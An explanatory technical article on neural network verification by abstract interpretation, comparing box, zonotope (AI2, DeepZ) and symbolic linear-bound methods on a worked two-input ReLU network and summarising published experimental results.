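# Abstract interpretation of neural networks: propagating reachable sets layer by layer, compared with merging neurons

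## The verification problem and the idea of over-approximation

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given range. Abstract interpretation is one of its main techniques. An analyser encloses the range of inputs in a simple geometric shape, then computes a second shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from it. The analyser repeats this for each remaining layer and checks the final shape against the requirement. Each shape may be larger than the set it encloses, so the method over-approximates what the network can do. If everything in the final shape meets the requirement, so does every output the network can produce from the given inputs.

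The technique comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs. Researchers began applying it to neural networks because networks are now used for tasks such as driving and aircraft collision avoidance, where a rare wrong output can be dangerous and good average accuracy offers little reassurance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. Of the seven tools that finished that competition, at least five propagate sets or bounds through the layers in some form.

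### Networks and properties

A feedforward network computes a function f that maps a vector of m numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, to a vector of n numbers. It applies a fixed sequence of layers that alternate between two types. An affine layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving Wx + b. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The coordinates of all these vectors are the network's neurons. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, are affine layers with repeated weights. In a classifier, each output coordinate is the score of one label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

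ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If we fix which ReLUs receive a positive input and which a negative one, the whole network is a single affine map, which is easy to reason about. But a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2^k such patterns, and the inputs in one region may produce a large number of them.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what a picture of a cat is, so one cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly in the way one can prove that a program computes factorials. People use learning for such tasks for that reason. Verification therefore aims at narrower statements, of the form "for any input in this region, the output lies in that set". A property is a pair (X, C), where X is a region of inputs and C is the set of permitted outputs. A network f satisfies the property if f(x) lies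 in C for every x in X.

The reachable set of a layer is the set of all values the layer can take when the input ranges over X. For the output layer, this set is f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}, so the property holds exactly when f(X) ⊆ C.

The standard case is local robustness, which requires all inputs in a small region around a given input x0 to receive the same label. Usually the region contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most some small number ε. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this requirement using a single number h(x), the smallest of the differences f_y(x) − f_i(x), where y is the correct label and i ranges over all other labels. The network is robust on the region if h(x) > 0 throughout it, meaning that y scores higher than every other label on every input in the region.

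Other properties have the same form. Albarghouthi describes a much-studied network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid an intruder by picking the action with the lowest score. One required property is that if the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft is flying fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Writing such conditions takes domain knowledge, and Albarghouthi, among others, argues that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

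### Why enumeration and testing fall short

The region contains too many images to run the network on each one, even though the number is finite because a computer stores each pixel with finite precision. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, consider images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to check, a number with 237 digits. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues take a picture of the digit 8 in which 84 bright pixels may become brighter, and count more than 10^1154 possible images at 64-bit precision.

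Testing checks only a sample of these inputs, ideally one chosen to expose failures. An adversarial attack such as projected gradient descent uses the gradient of the network's scores to search for inputs on which the correct label does worst. If the attack finds an input that the network mislabels, that single counterexample refutes the property. If it finds none, the property may hold, or the search may have missed a counterexample.

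Zhou and colleagues built networks that demonstrate this gap. For half of the examples in each dataset, they chose a random perturbation within the permitted range and a random wrong label. They then trained the network toward two conflicting goals. It had to give the wrong label at the planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier for attacks to find. It also had to withstand attacks on all the examples, so the team repeatedly searched for damaging perturbations and trained against the recent ones. Finally, they discarded every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. These cases show that a region can contain a counterexample even when strong attacks find none. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, because the team designed these networks to hide counterexamples.

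### Abstract interpretation

Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, trace the method to Grenoble. In 1974 Radhia Rezig, later Radhia Cousot, showed Patrick Cousot her sketches of a way to compute intervals that must contain the values of a program's variables. The two described the method in a September 1975 research report and gave it its mature form in a January 1977 conference paper. One example in the 1975 report is a loop that starts with j = 1 and adds 1 as long as j is at most 10. Their procedure establishes that j is at least 11 afterwards, without running the loop to its end. This is correct but less precise than the actual value, which is exactly 11. Such results are typical, because the analysis gives up precision to get a statement that covers every possible run.

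Loops were the hard part for the Cousots. An interval that grows with each pass through a loop can go on growing forever, so they introduced widening, which jumps to a safe bound (infinity, in the example) as soon as growth appears. Feedforward networks have no loops, so an analyser can go through the layers once and stop. In this respect they are easier to analyse than the programs the theory was made for. The method eventually proved useful in industry for those programs. The Cousots began the analyser Astrée in Paris in 2001. It checks C programs for errors such as overflow and division by zero, and its main early applications were at Airbus.

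The theory of abstract interpretation carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. An abstract domain is the family of shapes that an analyser may use to enclose sets, each with a finite description that a computer can work with. The simplest domain consists of boxes, which give every neuron its own interval. Zonotopes and general polyhedra can also record how neurons depend on one another, but they require more computation. The concretization function γ maps a description a to the set γ(a) of all points in the shape. The abstraction function α maps a set X to the description of a shape that contains it, so that X ⊆ γ(α(X)).

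An abstract transformer f# is the rule that turns an enclosure of a layer's inputs into an enclosure of its outputs. It is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The left side is the set of outputs from running the layer f on every point of the shape, which would take infinitely many evaluations. The right side comes from one finite calculation on the shape's description. Soundness requires the right side to contain everything in the left side, but it does not require the result to be tight. A transformer that always returned the whole space would be sound but would never prove anything useful. Researchers therefore look for transformers that are sound, tight and efficient, and most of the differences between methods are different compromises among these demands.

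Soundness of the single layers is enough for soundness of the network. Let f1 and f2 be consecutive layers with sound transformers f1# and f2#. Because f1# is sound,

f1(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f1#(a)).

Now apply f2 to both sides. A larger set of inputs can only have a larger set of outputs, so the inclusion survives:

f2(f1(γ(a))) ⊆ f2(γ(f1#(a))).

Because f2# is sound for every shape, it is sound for the shape f1#(a) in particular, and therefore

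f2(γ(f1#(a))) ⊆ γ(f2#(f1#(a))).

Chaining the last two inclusions shows that applying f1# and then f2# is a sound transformer for the two layers together. Repeating this step extends the result to a network of any depth. Gehr and colleagues prove this for networks made of affine, ReLU and max-pooling layers (a max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small patch). A designer therefore has to prove soundness only once for each type of layer, and it then holds for every network built from those types.

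To prove the property, the analyser computes α(X), pushes it through all the transformers to obtain a final description r, and checks whether γ(r) ⊆ C. If so, f(X) ⊆ γ(r) ⊆ C, and the property holds for every input in X. For robustness, the analyser performs this check by computing, for each rival label, a lower bound on the score of y minus the score of the rival. The check passes if every bound is positive.

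Composition also carries imprecision from one layer to the next. If the shape after the first layer contains points that no input can reach, the second transformer must cover the images of those points too, and it may add imprecision of its own.

### What a failed proof means

If γ(r) is not contained in C, the check fails because some point of the enclosure violates the requirement. That point may be spurious, meaning that no input in X produces it. Gehr and colleagues give a small example. The layer maps (x1, x2) to (2x1 − x2, x2), the region X consists of the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the requirement is that the first output be at least −2. The four actual first outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property holds. The smallest box around the four points lets x1 range over [0, 2] and x2 over [1, 3]. It contains the point (0, 3), which is not in X, and the layer maps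 that point to a first output of −3, so the proof fails. A zonotope around the same four points can exclude (0, 3). Its lowest first output is exactly −2, so the proof succeeds.

Such an analyser therefore has two possible answers, "proven" and "unknown". For a network with two labels, Singh and colleagues first try to prove that the network always outputs the first label, then that it always outputs the second. If both attempts fail, they report that they cannot prove the property.

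A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if it decides every property, true or false, given enough time. A single pass of abstract interpretation is sound but incomplete, which is why, as Albarghouthi notes, the literature also calls such methods approximate verification. A complete tool can still be built on these methods, for example by splitting a failed query into cases and bounding each case separately. In Kaulen and colleagues, the team behind PyRAT, an analyser built on zonotopes, states that the tool's output bounds always over-approximate and that on ReLU networks it always reaches a true or false verdict given enough time. However, the number of cases can grow very quickly, and every query in the competition has a time limit. The scoring reflects how the field ranks errors, with 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, none for an "unknown"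 or a timeout, and a 150-point penalty for a wrong verdict.

Soundness in this sense is proved for a method, and software that implements the method can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples and found bugs in three of the tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also note that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in one set of queries as proven. The organisers later traced this to a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

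### A small network for comparing methods

The analysis described so far keeps the network fixed and encloses the values that flow through it. Another approach abstracts the network itself by replacing groups of neurons with single neurons, so that the smaller network over-approximates the original, and then verifies the smaller network. With either approach, a proof about the abstraction also holds for the original, but a failure may be an artefact of the abstraction. The consequences of simplifying the values or the network are easiest to see when both approaches are applied to the same example.

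The example is a network that Singh and colleagues use to introduce their analyser, DeepPoly. The network has two inputs, which we can think of as a two-pixel image, and two outputs, the scores of two labels. Each affine step and each ReLU gets its own variable.

| Step | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Inputs | x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1] |
| Affine | x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2 |
| ReLU | x5 = max(0, x3), x6 = max(0, x4) |
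| Affine | x7 = x5 + x6, x8 = x5 − x6 |
| ReLU | x9 = max(0, x7), x10 = max(0, x8) |
| Outputs (affine) | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, x12 = x10 |

For example, the input (1, 1) gives x3 = 2 and x4 = 0, then x5 = 2 and x6 = 0, then x7 = x8 = 2, and then x11 = 5 and x12 = 2, so the first label scores higher by 3. The property to prove is that the first label scores higher for every input in the square, that is, x11 > x12.

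This network is small enough to solve exactly. Since x5 and x6 are never negative, their sum x7 is never negative either, so the ReLU that produces x9 leaves x7 unchanged. This gives x11 = x5 + x6 + x10 + 1. Because x12 = x10, the difference x11 − x12 is x5 + x6 + 1, which is at least 1, so the property is true.

Finding the full ranges requires checking the signs of x3 and x4. The two diagonals of the input square divide it into four triangles, and both signs are constant within each triangle.

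| Triangle | x11 | x12 | x11 − x12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0) | 2x1 + max(0, 2x2) + 1 | max(0, 2x2) | 2x1 + 1 |
| Top (x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≤ 0) | 2(x1 + x2) + 1 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 + 1 |
| Bottom (x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≥ 0) | x1 − x2 + 1 | 0 | x1 − x2 + 1 |
| Left (x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≤ 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the right triangle x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 lies between −x1 and x1. There x11 takes values from 1 to 5, x12 from 0 to 2, and the difference from 1 to 3. In the top triangle x1 + x2 runs from 0 to 2, which gives the same three ranges. The other two triangles add nothing new. Because the network is continuous, it attains every value in between, and the exact ranges over the whole square are

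x11 in [1, 5], x12 in [0, 2], x11 − x12 in [1, 3].

The third range does not follow from the other two. If x11 is at least 1 and x12 is at most 2, their difference could be as low as −1. The reachable set of the output pair (x11, x12) is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 2). The smallest box around this triangle also contains the point (1, 2), where the second label would have the higher score, although no input produces that point. Even exact intervals for the two outputs therefore fail to prove that x11 always exceeds x12, while an enclosure that tracks how the outputs vary together can prove it.

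## Propagating boxes and zonotopes

### Boxes

A box gives each neuron its own interval, so an analyser that works with boxes computes two numbers per neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound. Suppose a neuron computes y = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, and each input xi lies in [li, ui]. To make y as small as possible, we take the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. To make y as large as possible, we do the reverse. For a whole layer, let W⁺ hold the positive entries of the weight matrix and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new bounds are then

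l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU is easier because its output never falls when its input rises. The analyser only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same method works for every increasing activation function, including the sigmoid.

Propagating boxes takes about as little computation as an analysis can. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an average of two operations for each operation of the network, one for each end of the interval. These are ordinary matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors do well. Albarghouthi notes that scientists used interval arithmetic to track measurement errors before computer science existed, and that papers applying it to neural network verification began to appear in 2018.

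In the running example, x3 and x4 are the sum and the difference of two numbers in [−1, 1], so both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, x5 and x6 lie in [0, 2]. Their sum x7 lies in [0, 4] and their difference x8 in [−2, 2]. The second pair of ReLUs gives x9 in [0, 4] and x10 in [0, 2], and the outputs are x11 in [1, 7] and x12 in [0, 2]. Subtracting the interval for x12 from the interval for x11 puts x11 − x12 in [−1, 7], which contains negative numbers, so the proof fails.

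Each interval is the smallest one that follows from the intervals before it, but intervals don't record which values can occur together. For x5 to equal 2, both inputs must be 1. For x6 to equal 2, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be −1. No input does both, and the sum x7 never exceeds 2, but the box for (x5, x6) includes the corner (2, 2), so the upper bound on x7 comes out as 4. The final subtraction has a similar problem because x11 and x12 both contain x10. The lower bound of −1 combines an x11 in which x10 is 0 with an x12 in which x10 is 2.

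Albarghouthi demonstrates the effect with a tiny network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1].

For the running example there is a simple remedy. The outputs are affine functions of x9 and x10, so their difference is too, and we can work out its weights before we use any intervals:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

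The two occurrences of x10 cancel. Since x9 lies in [0, 4], the difference lies in [1, 5], which proves the property. The same method works for any classifier whose last layer is affine, by subtracting the rival label's row of weights from the correct label's row. PyRAT appends an extra layer to do this when it uses domains that relate neurons to one another, and the example shows that the method can also help with boxes.

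Folding the subtraction into the last layer removes only the imprecision introduced in that layer. The bound on x7 is still twice as high as it should be. Suppose we wanted to prove that the first score always stays below 6. This is true because its maximum is 5, but the box would give an upper bound of 7, and with only one score there would be nothing to cancel. To prove it, we need an enclosure that records how x5 and x6 depend on the same inputs.

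### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by an affine form,

x = α0 + α1ε1 + α2ε2 + … + αmεm,

where the α's are fixed numbers and each noise symbol εi may take any value in [−1, 1]. The number α0 is the centre. The neuron's range is easy to read off, because we can push every symbol to whichever end helps: x runs from α0 − (|α1| + … + |αm|) to α0 + (|α1| + … + |αm|).

For one neuron, this is just a longer way to write an interval. It becomes useful when several neurons share the same symbols. Albarghouthi gives three examples in the plane. The coordinates of (1 + ε1, 2 + ε2) share no symbol, so the shape is a square. In (2 + ε1, 2 + ε1), the coordinates are always equal, so the shape is a line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The coordinates of (2 + ε1, 3 + ε1 + ε2) share ε1 but not ε2, which produces a parallelogram. More symbols add more pairs of parallel sides. Every zonotope is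 symmetric about its centre, since flipping the signs of all the symbols reflects each point through the centre.

Any box is a zonotope. An input in [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)ε, with a separate symbol ε for each input. The usual input region for robustness, in which every pixel may vary by a fixed amount, is a box, so a zonotope represents it exactly.

Affine layers need none either. Write the forms of all the neurons in a layer together as c + Gε, where c is the vector of centres and G the matrix of coefficients. An affine layer turns this into

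W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The right side is also a zonotope, with the same symbols ranging over the same cube, and it contains exactly the points that the layer produces from the old zonotope. The form for x − x is zero because each coefficient cancels.

We can now see why the zonotope succeeded where the box failed on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) of the previous section. Gehr and colleagues enclose these points in the zonotope

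(1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2, 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3).

The layer's first output is 2x1 − x2. Substituting the two forms gives 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, whose lowest value is −2, exactly what the property allows. Part of the ε1 term cancels because raising ε1 raises both coordinates. The smallest box around the points contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates, and this zonotope contains 7. A general polyhedron, which may use any linear constraints and need not be symmetric, can contain as few as 5.

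### Splitting at zero and joining: AI2

Zonotopes lose precision at ReLU. If a neuron's range [l, u] lies entirely at or above zero, ReLU leaves its form unchanged. If the range lies entirely at or below zero, the new form is the constant 0. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable. ReLU sets its negative values to zero and keeps its positive values, and the resulting set is generally not a zonotope, so the analyser has to enclose it in one.

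AI2, the analyser of Gehr and colleagues, handles one neuron at a time. It cuts the zonotope into the part where the neuron is non-negative and the part where it is negative, leaves the first part unchanged, and sets the neuron to zero in the second. It then joins the parts by finding one zonotope that contains both. This method comes from program analysis, where it handles if-statements, and it works with any abstract domain that can cut, join and apply affine maps. AI2 handles max-pooling the same way, with one case for each neuron that might be the largest.

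In the four-point example, the zonotope after the affine layer is (0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3). The first coordinate ranges over [−2, 2] and is unstable, while the second ranges over [1, 3] and is stable. Cutting a zonotope in two usually doesn't produce two zonotopes, so AI2 approximates the cut by narrowing the range of a noise symbol. Here it restricts ε2 to [0, 1] for the non-negative part and to [−1, 0] for the negative part. Each piece covers its half of the shape and extends slightly past the cut. Setting the first coordinate of the negative piece to zero leaves the vertical segment (0, 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3). This segment happens to lie inside the non-negative piece, so the join is the non-negative piece.

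To show that the second output is at least as large as the first, we subtract the first form from the second and get 2 + ε3 − ε2. Its minimum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which proves the property. But the first output's form now ranges over [−1, 2], so AI2 can't prove that this output is non-negative, although every ReLU output is.

Joining is the slow step in this procedure, and it often loses precision. AI2 can postpone joining by keeping the pieces separate and analysing a set of zonotopes whose union encloses the reachable set. Each unstable neuron may double the number of pieces, so AI2 caps the set at N zonotopes. When the set exceeds this cap, AI2 repeatedly joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres until N remain. A larger N makes the analysis slower but usually lets it prove more.

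### One parallelogram per neuron: DeepZ

Later in 2018, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, replaced the cut and join with a formula made for ReLU. Their analyser, DeepZ, covers the graph of y = max(0, x) for x between l and u with a parallelogram that has two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. Such a parallelogram is easy to write as an affine form, and only the slope remains to be chosen.

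Consider the gap between ReLU and the line y = λx, that is, max(0, x) − λx, for a slope between 0 and 1. At x = l the gap is −λl. It shrinks to 0 at x = 0 and then grows again to (1 − λ)u at x = u. So the graph of ReLU lies in the strip between the line λx and a parallel line above it, and the height of the strip has to be the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The first of these grows as λ increases and the second shrinks. The strip is therefore lowest when they are equal:

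−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

At this slope the strip has height −ul/(u − l). (Slopes below 0 or above 1 only make it higher.) Let μ be half the height, μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). The middle of the strip is the line λx + μ, and ReLU never strays from it by more than μ. A new noise symbol can account for the deviation:

y = λx + μ + με_new, with ε_new in [−1, 1].

For every x in [l, u] there is a value of ε_new that makes y equal to max(0, x), so the rule is sound. The term λx keeps all the old symbols, so the output still depends on the inputs. The parallelogram's area is −ul, the smallest possible for a shape of this kind. If l = −2 and u = 2, the area is 4, while a box over the same range has area 8.

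Minimising the area for each neuron does not necessarily minimise the volume of the whole layer's zonotope. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues mention that an analyser could minimise this volume instead, but that doing so would take too much computation and require treating all the neurons together. Their rule changes only one neuron's form. It takes time proportional to the number of symbols, and an analyser can apply it to all the neurons of a layer in parallel. Albarghouthi remarks that zonotopes allow infinitely many ways to enclose a ReLU, and that it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

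The same construction works for sigmoid and tanh. DeepZ takes λ to be the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u, then draws a line of that slope through each end of the curve. The curve is at least this steep everywhere between l and u, so it stays on or above the line through its left end and on or below the line through its right end. Because these functions are curved, every such neuron needs a new symbol unless its input has only one possible value.

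### The running example with DeepZ

The two inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2. Both range over [−2, 2], which gives λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5. The two ReLUs add the symbols ε3 and ε4:

x5 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3
x6 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4.

When we add these to get x7, the terms in ε2 cancel and leave 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The zonotope partly captures the fact that x5 and x6 cannot both be 2. Because the range includes negative numbers, DeepZ treats the ReLU on x7 as unstable, with λ = 3/4 and μ = 3/8, and adds ε5. The ReLU on x8 adds ε6. The full calculation follows.

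| Neuron | Affine form | Zonotope | Box | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4 | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | ε2 + 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5 | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
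| x10 and x12 | 0.5 + 0.5ε2 + 0.25ε3 − 0.25ε4 + 0.5ε6 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | 2.625 + 0.75ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.625ε3 + 0.125ε4 + 0.375ε5 + 0.5ε6 | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x11 − x12 | 2.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5 | [0.25, 4] | [−1, 7], or [1, 5] after folding | [1, 3] |

The difference between the two scores is at least 0.25, so DeepZ proves the property. The last layer needs no special treatment, because subtracting the affine forms cancels x10. DeepZ also proves that the first score stays below 6, which the box could not.

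But the zonotope allows x7 to fall to −1, while the box correctly keeps it at 0 or above. This happens because the lower side of the parallelogram passes through the origin with a positive slope, so at x = l it lies below zero, at ul/(u − l), which is −1 for x3 and x4. Every box is a zonotope, and the zonotope analysis would be at least as tight as the box analysis everywhere if all the steps were affine. At an unstable ReLU, however, each method makes its own approximation, and neither result contains the other.

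The negative values loosen the bounds in later layers. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows how the errors accumulate in a similar small network with inputs in [0, 1]. DeepZ allows one ReLU output in the first hidden layer to fall to −0.5, and one layer later its lower bounds on both neurons are 0.5 too low. At the output, its lower bound on the score that should win is 1.65 and its upper bound on the rival score is 3.6, so the proof fails. Comparing the scores through their affine forms also fails, because the difference could still be as low as −0.45, even though the property is true.

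Box analysis takes little computation, so a tool can run it alongside zonotope analysis and intersect the results. Singh and colleagues (2019) describe each set by a zonotope together with an interval for every neuron, and use the intervals in the ReLU rule. PyRAT runs the box analysis by default alongside any other domain the user chooses, and intersects the two results. Lemesle and colleagues explain that this is useful at ReLU layers, where the interval rule adds no over-approximation of its own.

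In the running example, the intersection puts x7 in [0, 3], which is tighter than either method's bounds alone. The ReLU that produces x9 is now stable, so x9 = x7 and the symbol ε5 is no longer needed. Since x9 lies in [0, 3], x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 lies in [1, 4], and the lower bound is exact. The tool must keep the interval for x9 until the final check to get this result, because the affine form for x9, 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4, only puts the difference in [0, 4]. That lower bound of 0 is slightly worse than DeepZ's 0.25 and is too weak to show that the first score is strictly higher.

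### What AI2 could prove

AI2's experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they were the first to show that abstract interpretation could handle networks of a realistic size. Gehr and colleagues used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (grey handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They picked 10 images from each and combined every image with six brightening bounds δ between 0.001 and 0.085, which gave 60 robustness properties per dataset. For a given δ, each pixel whose value is at least 1 − δ may independently take any value from its original one up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. For each dataset the team trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, the largest of which had nine layers of 200 neurons (written 9×200).

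On the 9×200 MNIST network, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties, none with δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved 43. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. Both analyses ran on the same networks and properties, so at least 32 of the failures with boxes on MNIST were due to the box enclosure rather than the network. The networks were not specially trained to be easy to verify.

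Moving from one zonotope to a set of them helped less than moving from boxes to one zonotope. Gehr and colleagues report 45 proofs with sets of up to 64 zonotopes on the 9×200 MNIST network, two more than with one zonotope. They also write that the sets proved more properties at each of four brightening bounds, which would imply at least 47 proofs. One of these figures must be slightly off, but the comparison holds either way.

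The team also compared AI2 with Reluplex, then the leading complete solver, which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming to networks with ReLUs. Each tool had one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, the two proved roughly the same properties, apart from some on which Reluplex crashed. On the 6×200 network, AI2 proved 57 properties using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, and Reluplex proved 3. On the 9×200 network, Reluplex proved none, though it found counterexamples to some properties, which AI2 cannot do. Without the time limit, Reluplex often took more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved.

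AI2 also worked on convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support. The paper gives their size as 53,000 neurons. An analysis took at most a minute and a half on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. With δ at 0.025 and at 0.045, AI2 proved 80 percent of the properties of the MNIST network using zonotopes and none using boxes. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where AI2 proved the same properties with both domains at the two largest bounds. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes, but the analysis took several days even on the smallest networks, so the team left them out of the results.

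Ten images per dataset is a small sample, and the brightening regions are fairly easy to analyse because most of a digit image is black background, which doesn't change. In the image of the digit 8 described earlier, only 84 of the 784 pixels could vary, even at the largest bound.

In another experiment, Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes to compare ways of defending a network against attack. The fast gradient sign method computes one direction in the space of images and moves the input along it. The images it can reach within a given distance form a line segment, a zonotope with a single noise symbol. A box containing that segment would also include every other combination of those pixel changes. For 20 images, they searched for the longest segment that AI2 could prove safe. The average length was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences that add a penalty to the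 training objective, and 0.209 for training against a stronger attack that takes many small steps. The last defence did best on all 20 images. The proofs cover only one direction per image, so they rule out this attack but provide little information about inputs off the line.

### What DeepZ could prove

The DeepZ evaluation used harder regions, in which every pixel may change by up to a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. It covered the first 100 test images of each dataset and allowed 10 minutes per run. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, AI2 was much slower than DeepZ and proved considerably fewer properties. DeepZ had the same precision as Fast-Lin, a tool that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, and was up to 2.5 times faster.

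The headline result concerns a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons. DeepZ proved 97 percent of the properties with pixel changes of up to 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. Results on a smaller convolutional network, with 34,688 hidden neurons, show how quickly the method weakens as the region grows:

| Largest change per pixel | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
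| 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |

Some of this decline may reflect real counterexamples, which a larger region is more likely to contain. DeepZ had more difficulty with a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, where it proved 50 percent of the properties for changes of only 0.006.

The size of these networks can be misleading, because the team trained all of them with DiffAI, which runs abstract interpretation during training and rewards the network for being provably robust. This makes them much easier to verify than ordinary networks. When Singh and colleagues later compared DeepZ with DeepPoly, they included an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons and no defensive training. DeepZ proved only 46 percent of its properties for pixel changes of up to 0.01. That network is almost fifty times smaller than the one with 88,500 neurons, and the permitted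 changes are ten times smaller, so training matters more here than the number of neurons.

### The cost of noise symbols

The running times in the table rise with the size of the region, even though the network stays the same, because a larger region leads to more noise symbols. It widens the neurons' ranges, which makes more ReLUs unstable, and every unstable ReLU adds a symbol. An MNIST image in which all the pixels may vary starts with 784 symbols. An affine layer has to transform the centre of the zonotope and the coefficients of every symbol, so with m symbols it takes about as much computation as running the layer m + 1 times. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations gain a symbol at practically every neuron whatever the size of the region, and in the DeepZ experiments their running times hardly depended on it.

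PyRAT can limit the number by merging symbols once there are too many. Merging is sound if the new zonotope contains the old one, but it gives up some of the relations between neurons. A simple way to do it is to replace the unwanted terms in each neuron's form with one fresh symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of their absolute values. In the running example, this would turn

x7 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4 and x8 = ε2 + 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4

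into x7 = 1 + ε1 + ε′ and x8 = ε2 + ε″. Each neuron keeps its range. But the sum x7 + x8, which was 1 + ε1 + ε2 + ε3 and could reach 4, can now reach 5. Here we have swapped two symbols for two and gained nothing. In a layer of 200 neurons, the same step can replace several thousand old symbols with 200 new ones.

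## Linear bounds traced back to the input

An analyser can also record how neurons depend on one another without noise symbols, by storing linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the neurons before it. Whenever it needs a numerical bound, it substitutes these expressions backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. DeepPoly and CROWN both work this way, and many current verifiers build on them.

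### Exact expressions and fresh symbols

A simple version of the idea keeps only exact expressions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, give each input a symbol and write each neuron as an affine function of these symbols where possible. Stable ReLUs are exact, as with zonotopes. An unstable ReLU's output has no single affine expression, so the analyser gives it a new symbol with the range [0, u].

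In one example, the inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], the two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x − y, and the output is the first minus the second. Neither hidden neuron can be negative, so the output is x + 4y, which lies in [16, 22]. Boxes give the wider range [14, 24]. But if y lies in [4.5, 5] instead, x − y can be negative, and the output becomes 2x + 3y − s, where s is a new symbol in [0, 1.5]. This gives [20, 27], the same range boxes give, because the expression treats s as independent of x and y.

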